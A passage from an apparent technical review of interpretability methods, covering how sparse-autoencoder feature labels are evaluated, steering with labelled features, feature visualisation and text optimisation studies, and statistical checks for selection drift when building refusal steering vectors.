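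Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training it to use few features at once can leave the mathematics feature inactive on passages about algebra. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, which fits this explanation because wider SAEs have more specialised features.

The 6% figure may not apply to SAE features in general. The filters removed 79% of the sampled features and may have kept simple ones more often. The generated passages also mostly imitated top examples, where we would expect a feature to be most reliable. Low sensitivity matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" misses half of all harmful requests, its inactivity is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

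### Steering with a labelled feature

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical dose and seeing whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one cell of a larger grid. The grid combines a range of doses with three kinds of intervention: steering with one feature, with several features together, and along a random direction that distorts the activations by a matching amount.

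One feature in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top examples, but adding more of the feature removed disclaimers, so the label did not describe its effect. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a dose of 500, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and at 1,000 it gave no disclaimers. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a feature with a similar label at a dose of −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

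Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the behaviour within one range of doses (an activation regime), not what changes along the direction as a whole (the causal axis). The result on Gemma is cleaner because the text stayed coherent by every measure they used. However, a negative dose subtracts the feature, so the label predicts fewer disclaimers. The only unexpected part is that another distinctive voice replaced them.

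On Qwen, the effect does contradict the label, but only a minority of the answers at a dose of 500 were fully coherent. That dose is about 60% of the typical length of an activation during a reply, which is large enough that it may push the activation off the manifold. The philosopher's voice might therefore come from the distortion rather than from a second meaning of the feature. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because the doses that changed the model's style had already degraded its text.

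In the grid, suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions with matching distortion produced it in 6 of 2,400 answers. The features' labels have to do with philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder, so a reader would not expect suppressing the features to affect recipes.

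For some features, a label based on outputs may be more useful than one based on inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple pattern in the texts that activated it. When it was active, though, it led the model to write words associated with reputation. They also found a slight tendency for features with poor input-based labels to have effects that were easier to describe.

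### Scores that share the flaw

A common way to evaluate a label is to show people the top-activating examples and ask whether each one fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, proved that this method measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label. It does not measure precision, the share of label-fitting inputs that activate the unit. Tian and colleagues' "sensitivity" is close to precision in this sense, because it measures how often the feature activates on text with the pattern.

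Their example is a unit that responds to pets. The dataset has six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the first three activate the unit. The last column gives the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
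| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Raters who see only the top images cannot tell that bears, monkeys and flamingos do not activate it. They also cannot tell when a label is too narrow to cover the unit's weaker activations, because they do not see those images either. A label can therefore be too general in one respect and too specific in another and still get a perfect score.

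Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for evaluating labels. They took a correct label, doubled the number of inputs it applied to by adding inputs at random, and checked whether each measure fell. Recall never fell, while the correlation between the label and the activation across all inputs fell for 99.9% of the units.

The same correlation worked much worse with top-and-random sampling, a common way to save money. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, the correlation fell for only 60% of the units. For example, suppose a unit for a rare concept is active on 0.5% of inputs, and a bad label covers those inputs plus another 0.5% that leave the unit inactive. Half of the inputs that fit the label are errors, but 25 random inputs have an 88% chance of including none of them, in which case the good and bad labels get the same score.

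The researchers also tested how well each measure separated correct labels from incorrect ones, using units with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0, correlation across all inputs scored 0.88, the best result of any measure. With top-and-random sampling, correlation scored 0.66.

The choice of test inputs can also affect which labelling method seems best. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They based each label on either five of each neuron's top 20 image–text pairs or five pairs drawn at random from 23,000. They scored both kinds of label on five other pairs from the top 20, by correlating the activations predicted from the label with the real ones.

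| Type of neuron | Label from top pairs | Label from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Responds to text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Responds to both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

They concluded that top examples give more accurate labels. But the test pairs, though new, also came from the top 20, so the comparison covers only the neurons' strongest activations. As with circular selection, holding out examples does not remove a shift caused by the ranking itself. Random pairs are also a weak alternative, because many may hardly activate the neuron. Drawing examples from across each neuron's active range, both to write the labels and to test them, would be more informative.

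### Sampling the whole range

Paulo and colleagues sampled activating examples more broadly, either at random or from each decile, and the two methods gave similar results. Both produced labels that covered more of the feature's range, but some labels were too broad to capture anything meaningful, and some fitted the top examples less well.

To evaluate labels, they recommend detection, in which a model uses a label to predict which texts activate the feature. Because some of the texts don't activate it, detection can penalise labels that are too general. It is also at least five times cheaper than simulation, the older method, in which a model uses the label to predict the activation at every token.

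Detection can still make a label look much more precise than it is, because half of the test texts activate the feature, while hardly any ordinary texts do. If a label leads the scoring model to accept 90% of activating texts and 2% of the others, its accuracy on the balanced test is 94%. But if the feature is active in one text in 10,000, fewer than one in 200 of the texts accepted from the full corpus would activate it. This is consistent with the tests of evaluation measures, where balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of units after the number of inputs fitting the label doubled.

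Importance sampling can account for how rare a concept is without having people judge every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used it to estimate the correlation between a label and a neuron's activation across all 50,000 images in a standard test set. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 per label.

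The idea is to choose informative images more often and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of choosing image x in a uniform draw, q(x) its probability under the new scheme, and h(x) the quantity we want to average. Then

average of h(x) over the pool = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over images drawn with probability q(x).

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 images activate a neuron strongly, and we draw half of the sample from those 100. Each strongly activating image is then 50 times as likely to appear as in a uniform draw, so it gets a weight of 1/50, or 0.02, while each other image gets 1.98. Top-and-random sampling also uses many strongly activating inputs but doesn't apply these weights.

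When estimating a correlation, h(x) is the product of two standardised variables, the neuron's activation and whether the image fits the label. The ideal scheme draws images in proportion to the size of this product. Since the second variable requires human judgement, the researchers used a guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also added a small constant so that every image could be drawn, because reweighting cannot correct for images that never appear.

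This method needed about 30 times fewer human ratings than uniform sampling for a similar error. Most concepts are rare, so a small uniform sample may contain no image that fits the label. Drawing images in proportion to the squared activation helped less, but it doesn't require a second model. A better way to combine conflicting ratings reduced the number needed by roughly another factor of five. Evaluating each label then cost $0.72, with an expected error of 12% to 16% in the correlation.

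The researchers then compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation. The other four averaged 0.12 to 0.16, though mistakes by the raters probably lowered all the scores.

Linear Explanations was the only method fitted to the whole range of activations, and the researchers think this is why it scored highest. Another possible reason is that it chose labels using SigLIP, whose predictions were also used in one version of the scores. But it still scored highest when the scores used only human ratings.

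### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much label scores depend on choices unrelated to the feature. They varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels, and compared the effects with that of changing the type of SAE. They used two language models and four kinds of score.

For every score on both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did. On the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11%, for detection scores on the larger model, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

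They also calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score from one run to the next. Across different random draws, it was slightly below zero for simulation scores and 0.07 to 0.18 for detection scores, so a feature's score on one draw gave little or no information about its score on the next. Rewording the labels mattered much less, with a correlation of at least 0.82 for both scores.

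This instability does not show up in average scores. On the smaller model, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code. Paulo and colleagues also found that average scores hardly changed when they used a different corpus from the SAE's training data. Comparisons of averages over many features may therefore be fairly reliable, but a researcher who picks the ten best-labelled features for steering might get a different ten from another sample.

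Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting differences in scores. They acknowledge that this tests the consistency of the scores, not their accuracy. Their detection score used top-activating examples as positive cases, so a label that fitted only the strongest activations could score well on every draw.

### When strong activations may be enough

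There are still reasonable arguments for basing labels on strong activations. In an SAE, a response ten times as strong contributes ten times as much to the reconstructed activation. Weak responses may be mostly noise from an imperfect SAE, and covering them could make a label vaguer without making it more useful. Paulo and colleagues got overly broad labels from some of their wider samples, which lends this some support.

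How well this argument holds depends on how activation strengths are distributed. If a feature's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution, the strongest tenth supply 33% of the feature's total contribution, or 60% if we square each contribution to give large ones more weight. In the earlier case, the top 20 examples were only 2% of the active tokens, so they would supply 10% of the total, or 25% with squaring. Under these assumptions, strong activations deserve extra weight, but the top 20 are too narrow a sample of them.

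A larger contribution also does not always change the output more. A weak activation could change the answer when the model is close to undecided about refusing, while a strong one might have no effect when the model would refuse anyway. One could test the noise explanation directly by setting a feature's weak activations to zero and measuring how much the model's answers change.

Oikarinen and colleagues, whose crowd-sourced study covered neurons in image classifiers, suggest that top examples may describe SAE features better than neurons, because SAE features more often respond to a single concept. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is more likely to respond to something different when it is moderately active than when it is most active.

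A neuron can also look easier to interpret without being fully understood. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to a model's architecture that raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable pattern from 35% to 60%. According to the post, the change may also have hidden other features and made some hard-to-interpret neurons even harder to interpret.

Researchers can select neurons by their effect on the output instead of by their strongest examples. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it contributed to a Llama model's choice between singular and plural verbs, averaged over 300 pairs of simple sentences. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. This score includes weak activations if they affect the answer. It doesn't provide a label, but someone writing one could rank or sample examples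 by effect as well as by activation, and check whether the two sets suggest the same description.

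## Inputs optimised for a score compared with inputs selected by it

Top-activating examples can only show what a corpus happens to contain. Activation maximisation avoids this limit by constructing an input instead of choosing one. With an image model, the researcher usually starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

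new x = x + η·∇a(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is a small step size. Several hundred steps produce a synthetic image called a feature visualisation, which usually activates the unit much more strongly than natural images do. These steps alone tend to produce noisy patterns, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images.

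Optimisation can produce inputs that no dataset contains, whereas selection can only return inputs already in the pool. For example, a corpus of 10 million tokens has fewer than 10 million passages of 36 tokens, while a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 5 × 10¹⁹⁴ sequences of that length.

### Sampling many times and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling lies between the two. A generative model writes n candidates, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. The winner may be a text that no dataset contains, but it is always something the model could have written unprompted by the score. The natural reference distribution is therefore the model's ordinary output, and the drift from it, measured by KL divergence, has a simple bound:

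KL(best-of-n ‖ ordinary output) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats. That is about 1 nat less than for the top 1% of a pool, because the best of 100 candidates falls in the top 1% only 63% of the time.

To derive the formula, let u be a candidate's percentile in the score ranking, from 0 to 1. For the best of n candidates, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The divergence is the average of this logarithm for the winner. The winner's average log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

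Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation ignores repeated outputs. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. If a chat model's highest-scoring answer is a stock refusal that it writes 30% of the time, the divergence levels off at log(1/0.3) = 1.2 nats as n grows. The bound is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ equal to one in a million.

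Best-of-n is also less severe than a cut-off because a low-scoring text can still be selected if the other candidates score even lower. The divergence in the opposite direction is therefore finite, whereas it is infinite for top-k selection. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n, or 94 nats for n = 100.

Drawing more samples soon stops raising the best score by much. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 candidates averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Finding one candidate at 10 standard deviations would take about 10²³ samples. Gradient steps do not have this limit, because each one starts where the last one ended.

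### Which images help people predict a unit's response

One argument for feature visualisations is that they separate what activates a unit from what often appears alongside it. Natural images of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the dog's face, so they may not reveal which of the two activates the unit. A synthetic image could in principle contain only the eye.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well natural and synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit in Inception-V1, a vision network also called GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new natural images activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the references were the natural images that activated the unit most, and 82% of the time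 when the references were synthetic. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were also faster and more confident with the natural images.

That experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave a larger gap, 91% against 72%. With a single reference image instead of a full set, accuracy was 73% for natural images and 65% for synthetic ones. Experts did no better than lay people.

Natural references might have an unfair advantage because the test images were natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict how units respond to natural inputs. This is reasonable, but their task doesn't test whether synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

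In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether reference images help people predict how a change to an image affects a unit's activation. They took a natural image that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with natural images and other alternatives, and 60% with no references. Choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63%. The study, with 323 crowdworkers, found no significant advantage for synthetic images over the other references, although they were supposed to be most useful for this kind of question.

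The results on natural images extend to other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on nine models, and natural top images helped people more than synthetic ones for every model. For two of the models, they also made the task slightly harder by drawing test images from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of using the most and least activating images. They kept the same references. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones.

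The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the harder test images did not come from a separate cluster where the unit might respond to something else. Both optimised and selected reference images show the extreme end of a unit's range, and people could not apply what they learned from them to images with even slightly lower activations.

### How a network processes synthetic images

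Synthetic images may help less because the network processes them differently from natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If a feature visualisation of the cat unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

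They computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images at each layer, then rescaled it. A value of 1 means a visualisation is as similar to natural images of its class as those images are to each other. A value of 0 means it is only as similar to them as natural images of different classes are to each other. For instance, if the correlation at one layer were 0.5 within a class, 0.3 between classes and 0.34 for the visualisation, the rescaled value would be 0.2.

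The values were roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for pictures of pizza or aeroplanes as to those for a cat visualisation. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, because a visualisation could depict a cat in unusual colours. It is more of a problem in the middle layers, which are thought to respond to parts of objects.

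Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes visualisations differently because they are out of distribution relative to the training photographs. They repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained none of the classes that the network was trained on. Except in the last few layers, the network processed images of the same class from these collections much more similarly than it processed visualisations and photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, though the visualisations may be much further from the training data than either collection.

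Natural top images pass this check almost automatically because they are natural images, but that doesn't make them a reliable guide to what the unit responds to. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the top images for a unit that responds to grass may be realistic pictures of cows. Someone who can modify a network can also make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

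### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much we can infer about a unit from its extremes, even with perfect visualisations. If we know only which inputs give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, we can guess the midpoint between the two activations for every other input and be wrong by at most half the range. They proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for increasing functions.

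Knowing the inputs that minimise and maximise a unit's activation doesn't tell us its activation at the inputs in between. Suppose a unit has a single input x between 0 and 1, with a minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The activation could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1, or it could rise steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. At x = 0.5, the activation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so we can't tell whether it is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the cases.

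The same limit applies to the natural images that score highest. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near them. Assuming more about the function helps only when the assumption is very strong, for example that the function is a straight line in one variable.

This worst-case result shows that a counterexample always exists. It does not show that trained networks often contain one, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The result is compatible with the 82% accuracy that people reached with synthetic images, because a guess can suit a particular unit without being guaranteed to suit others. The evidence that the problem is common in practice comes from the harder version of the human task, where a small step away from the extremes removed most of the participants' understanding.

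### Optimising text while keeping it fluent

Text is harder to optimise than images because a token can't change by a small amount. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would raise a feature's activation, tries some of the promising ones, and keeps the versions with the highest value of

activation + λ × (average log-probability of the tokens).

The second term penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Running the search with several values of λ gives a range of texts, from garbled ones with very high activations to fluent ones with lower activations.

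Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built the *ContextBench* benchmark to measure the trade-off between activating a feature strongly and keeping the text fluent, using 205 SAE features from a Gemma model and a Llama model. They measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, and accepted only texts scoring between 3 and 9, a range chosen to match human writing. Text below this range is often repetitive, and text above it is clearly not fluent. Each method's result for a feature is the strongest activation it achieves within the range. To check the measure, they had five people rate 80 passages, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy.

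They also introduced a variant called EPO-Inpainting. Every 15 steps, it keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random quarter of the others. A second language model then rewrites the rest so that the passage reads more naturally. Several tokens can therefore change together, which helps when no single swap would improve the text.

In the detailed results for 102 Gemma features, EPO-Inpainting beat the top corpus examples on 96.9% of features. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the strongest one recorded from the corpus. On this scale, EPO-Inpainting averaged 3.79 and the corpus examples 0.85. GPT-4o, which was given the corpus examples and a description of the feature but not Gemma's activations, averaged 0.45. One corpus example scored 35 when none should have exceeded 1, so the averages are less reliable than the share of features won.

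Optimised text sometimes showed that a feature was poorly labelled. The top corpus examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading description and responded mostly to the number "1". In such cases, optimisation supplied examples that were missing from the corpus and so could not have been selected from it.

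### Fluent text can still be unrepresentative

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use than garbled ones, and that they reveal more general patterns. The first claim is plausible, but a set of fluent inputs can still be unrepresentative, because fluency is judged one text at a time. For example, a thousand well-written questions about a single poison would be a bad sample of the requests that a chat model refuses.

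The fluency window is also wide. If the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, a value of 3 corresponds to an average token probability of about 1 in 20, and a value of 9 to about 1 in 8,100. The human raters judged how natural the passages sounded, not how likely anyone was to write them. Graham and colleagues note that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repetition, and that it depends on which language model computes it. Tightening the window would therefore push the texts towards stock wording, as ranking refusals by likelihood does, rather than make them typical.

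A second task in the benchmark shows how optimisation can raise the score in unintended ways. Each method had to rewrite one sentence of a short story to make a chosen word more likely at a later point in the story. In one story, economic experts judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the chosen word is "rash". EPO wrote a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The sentence was nonsense, but a fluent mention of shingles could make "rash" more likely in the same way. In another story, adding "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the likely continuation from "secure" to "vulnerable".

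Graham and colleagues checked the results for 20 stories for such shortcuts. EPO had inserted the chosen word directly in 8 of them, while a variant in which GPT-4o periodically rewrote the candidates had done so in only 2. Filtering out the chosen word would remove this shortcut, but not those that nobody has noticed yet. Some shortcuts are also informative, because a text that exploits a particular word can show that the feature responds to that word and not to the concept in its label.

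The experiments on images are a further reason for doubt. The method that produced those visualisations had constraints meant to make them look natural, yet the network still processed them differently from photographs through most of its layers. ContextBench doesn't make the equivalent comparison for text, so we don't know whether its fluent passages produce high activations in the same way as ordinary passages do.

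The difference between optimised and ordinary text matters most to someone building a steering vector from optimised texts. If only the positive pole contains optimised texts, the vector will include whatever distinguishes them from ordinary text. But an unusual text may be exactly what a researcher needs to find out what could activate a feature.

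## Checks that reveal selection drift

Nine checks are useful for detecting selection drift. The easiest need only the texts and their scores, and the hardest need steered text and someone to judge it. Most compare the selected inputs with the candidate pool, so they cannot detect differences between the pool and the requests real users send. Only the last check, a test on inputs that the score did not select, can detect those differences, and only if the inputs come from real use.

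### Sources, lengths and styles

A good first check is a table comparing the selected examples with the pool they came from. Useful rows include the share of examples from each source, the median length of requests and responses, the share of responses that open with a stock phrase, and the number of near-duplicates.

A table of source counts should have separate columns for each pole, because the steering vector is a difference between the poles. In the selected set that failed on Llama, WildJailbreak supplied 103 of the 256 examples, of which 29 were refused and 74 answered. Given the pool sizes that Bodin and colleagues report, a random draw would contain about 23 refused and 28 answered, give or take 5. The answered count is far outside what chance would produce and the refused count is unremarkable, which the total alone would not show.

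For a numerical property such as length, it helps to divide the difference in means between the selected examples and the whole pole by the pole's standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the top 128 of 5,000 examples average 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score. If those examples are also 1.2 standard deviations shorter on average than the whole pole, the correlation between score and length is about −0.5 (−1.2 / 2.33).

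The table covers only properties that somebody thought to list. Karamcheti and colleagues found their unlearnable questions by reading them, so reading 20 selected examples next to 20 random ones may reveal properties the table misses. A difference in the table may not affect the activations. If the mix of sources differs between the poles, the simplest remedy is to rank examples within each source and take the same number from that source for each pole.

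### Random subsets of equal size

A vector from 128 selected examples per pole will differ from the whole-pool vector even if selection does no harm, because any small sample is noisy. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within a pole, and assume it is the same for both poles. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the total variance over all the entries of an activation. The average squared distance between the mean of n random examples and the true mean is tr(Σ)/n. Subtracting one pole's mean from the other's adds their average squared errors, giving 2tr(Σ)/n.

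In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is usually almost perpendicular to the true vector v. The estimated vector is then the long side of a right-angled triangle, and its cosine with v is about

|v| / √(|v|² + 2tr(Σ)/n).

Suppose that |v| = 10, tr(Σ) = 2,000 and n = 128 per pole. The vector from a random set then has a cosine of 10/√(100 + 31.25) = 0.87 with the true vector, an angle of 29 degrees. Someone who saw the same cosine for a selected set might mistakenly blame the selection. Two random subsets would have a cosine of only 0.76 with each other, because both contain noise. Reaching 0.99 with the true vector would take about 2,000 examples per pole. These numbers vary a lot between models and datasets (random subsets on Llama had an average cosine of 0.972), so each project needs its own baseline.

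The noise shrinks in the same way for other kinds of direction. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate examples of a concept from N random inputs. They proved that the variance of these directions falls roughly as 1/N, both for classifier weights and for differences of means. Their analysis kept the concept examples fixed, so increasing N makes the direction more stable but does not correct for unrepresentative concept examples.

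They also found that a number computed from the direction can stay noisy after the direction has settled. Their example is the share of inputs for which moving along the direction raises the model's score for a class. When an input is barely sensitive to the direction, the sign of the effect can switch from one run to the next. The steering results of random subsets are therefore worth comparing, as well as their cosines.

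If selection were harmless, the selected set would score below all R random subsets with probability 1/(R + 1), which is 9% for ten subsets, 5% for 19 and 1% for 99. Cosines take almost no compute once the activations are saved, so 99 subsets are practical for cosine tests. For steering tests, 19 may be a reasonable compromise.

Random subsets have the same faults as the pool, and with small samples their noise can hide moderate drift. They also don't show why a selected set differs. If the selected set falls outside the range of the random subsets, a researcher can look for the cause or use the whole pool instead.

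Claims about features need to be tested against randomized features as well as randomly chosen examples. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These controls scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the controls scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72. A feature can therefore have convincing top examples and a good score even if the SAE didn't need to learn it from the model.

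### Bottom-ranked examples

Repeating the calculation on the lowest-scoring examples takes little extra work. If the average activation changes in proportion to the score, the top and bottom sets move equally far in opposite directions. The average of their vectors should then be about as close to the whole-pool vector as the vector from a random subset of twice the size. The separations for Min-K%++ on Llama fit this pattern along the refusal direction. The d′ was 1.99 for the top third and 3.41 for the bottom third, and their average of 2.70 is close to the 2.75 for the full poles.

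If the average of the two vectors is further from the whole-pool vector than that, the two ends of the ranking probably share something that the middle lacks. If the score is an average likelihood, short texts are one possible cause.

Similar cosines for the top and bottom sets are not evidence that selection is harmless, because two vectors can have the same cosine with a third and still point in different directions. For example, (3, 0.88) and (3, −0.88) both have a cosine of 0.96 with (3, 0) but are 33 degrees apart. A better result for the top set than for the bottom set also doesn't show that selection helped, since on Tülu the whole pool did about as well as the top sets.

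The score selects the bottom set just as much as the top set. If the bottom set steers better, that is more reasonably seen as a reason to drop the score than to use the bottom set instead.

### How far each pole's mean moved

To find out whether the drift affects the vector, compute how far selection moved the mean of the refused pole, Δ₊, and the mean of the answered pole, Δ₋. Let a₊ and a₋ be the parts of these shifts along the whole-pool vector v, and let c₊ and c₋ be the parts at right angles to it. The selected vector is at an angle θ to v, where

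tan θ = |c₊ − c₋| / (|v| + a₊ − a₋)

as long as the denominator is positive.

For example, if |v| = 10 and the sideways shifts differ by 4, the vector turns by 22 degrees. If the poles also move 3 units closer together, it turns by 30 degrees.

Sampling noise makes the sideways part look larger than it is. With a total variance of 2,000 and 128 examples, a pole's mean has an error of about 4 units even without drift. One way to correct for this is to split the selected examples at random into two halves and take the dot product of the halves' shifts. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out, and the dot product estimates the squared length of the true shift.

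Equal shifts in the two poles need no correction if the only aim is a difference-of-means vector, because they cancel. If the shifts are unequal but lie along v, only the vector's length changes, so adjusting the dose is enough. Unequal shifts perpendicular to v change the vector's direction, so the examples need to change, for instance by matching the poles on source and length.

This check covers only the means. Probes and the closed-form steering method of Dixon and colleagues also depend on the spread of the examples, so either can change even when both means stay the same. The quality of the pool also limits the quality of the whole-pool vector.

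### A sweep of the selection threshold

Repeating the selection at several thresholds shows whether the vector's direction changes gradually, or changes abruptly near the top of the ranking, which a single selected set cannot show.

The figures below are for an invented pool of 5,000 refused and 5,000 answered requests, with |v| = 10 and tr(Σ) = 2,000 as before. Selection moves the refused mean sideways by 3 units for each standard deviation it adds to the average score, and doesn't move the answered mean. All cosines are with the true vector.

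| Kept in each pole | Examples per pole | Random subset | Selected set | Selected set without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 2.6% | 128 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% lowers the cosine of the selected set from 0.86 to 0.64, but most of that drop comes from having fewer examples. To keep the noise constant, the researcher can compare 128 random examples from the top 50%, 128 random examples from the top 10%, and the top 128. In this pool, their cosines would be about 0.85, 0.79 and 0.75.

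A sudden change near the top of the score range suggests that a different kind of input dominates there, such as corrupted text from a small source. It is best to read those inputs and remove them if they don't belong. A gradual change is a reason to choose the mildest threshold that still removes most of the mislabelled examples.

The sweep can miss drift that is already complete at the loosest threshold. If every response in the top half opens with the same apology, tightening the threshold cannot increase the share of apologies, and the curve may look flat. The plot should therefore also show the share in the whole pool.

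### Selecting again without the surface features

Regression helps show whether the drift comes from properties the researcher can name, such as length, source and style. Within each pole, the researcher fits the score as a weighted sum of these properties, then ranks the examples by the residual, the part of the score the fit doesn't explain. If the vector from the new top 128 is as close to the whole-pool vector as vectors from random subsets are, those properties probably caused the change in direction.

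Surface features can matter even when they explain a small share of a score's variance. In the refusal study, Bodin and colleagues found that four surface features explained 19% of the variance of Min-K%++ on Llama, a correlation of 0.44. If scores are normally distributed, this correlation is enough to shift the top 128 of 5,000 examples by one standard deviation along the relevant combination of features. The other 81% of the variance would remain after the regression and could also change the vector's direction.

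The residual has no linear relationship with the features over the whole pole, but its highest values may still be associated with some of them. If scores vary more among short responses, short responses will still fill both ends of the new ranking. The table of sources and lengths is therefore worth remaking for the new selection.

Regression can also remove useful information. A stock apology is a surface feature but also good evidence that a response is a refusal, so removing its effect may select examples that are both less formulaic and less clearly refusals. If the turn persists after the regression, it comes from something not on the list, which a classifier may help find.

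### A classifier that tries to spot the selected inputs

If a classifier can tell selected inputs from unselected ones, their distributions differ. This is the idea of a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps, which apply here as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of selected and unselected inputs from one pole, and label each input by its group.
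2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test inputs.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the two groups have the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n test inputs is roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 128 selected and 128 unselected inputs, half of them held out, the test set has 128 inputs and the standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points. An accuracy above about 57% would be significant at the 5% level.

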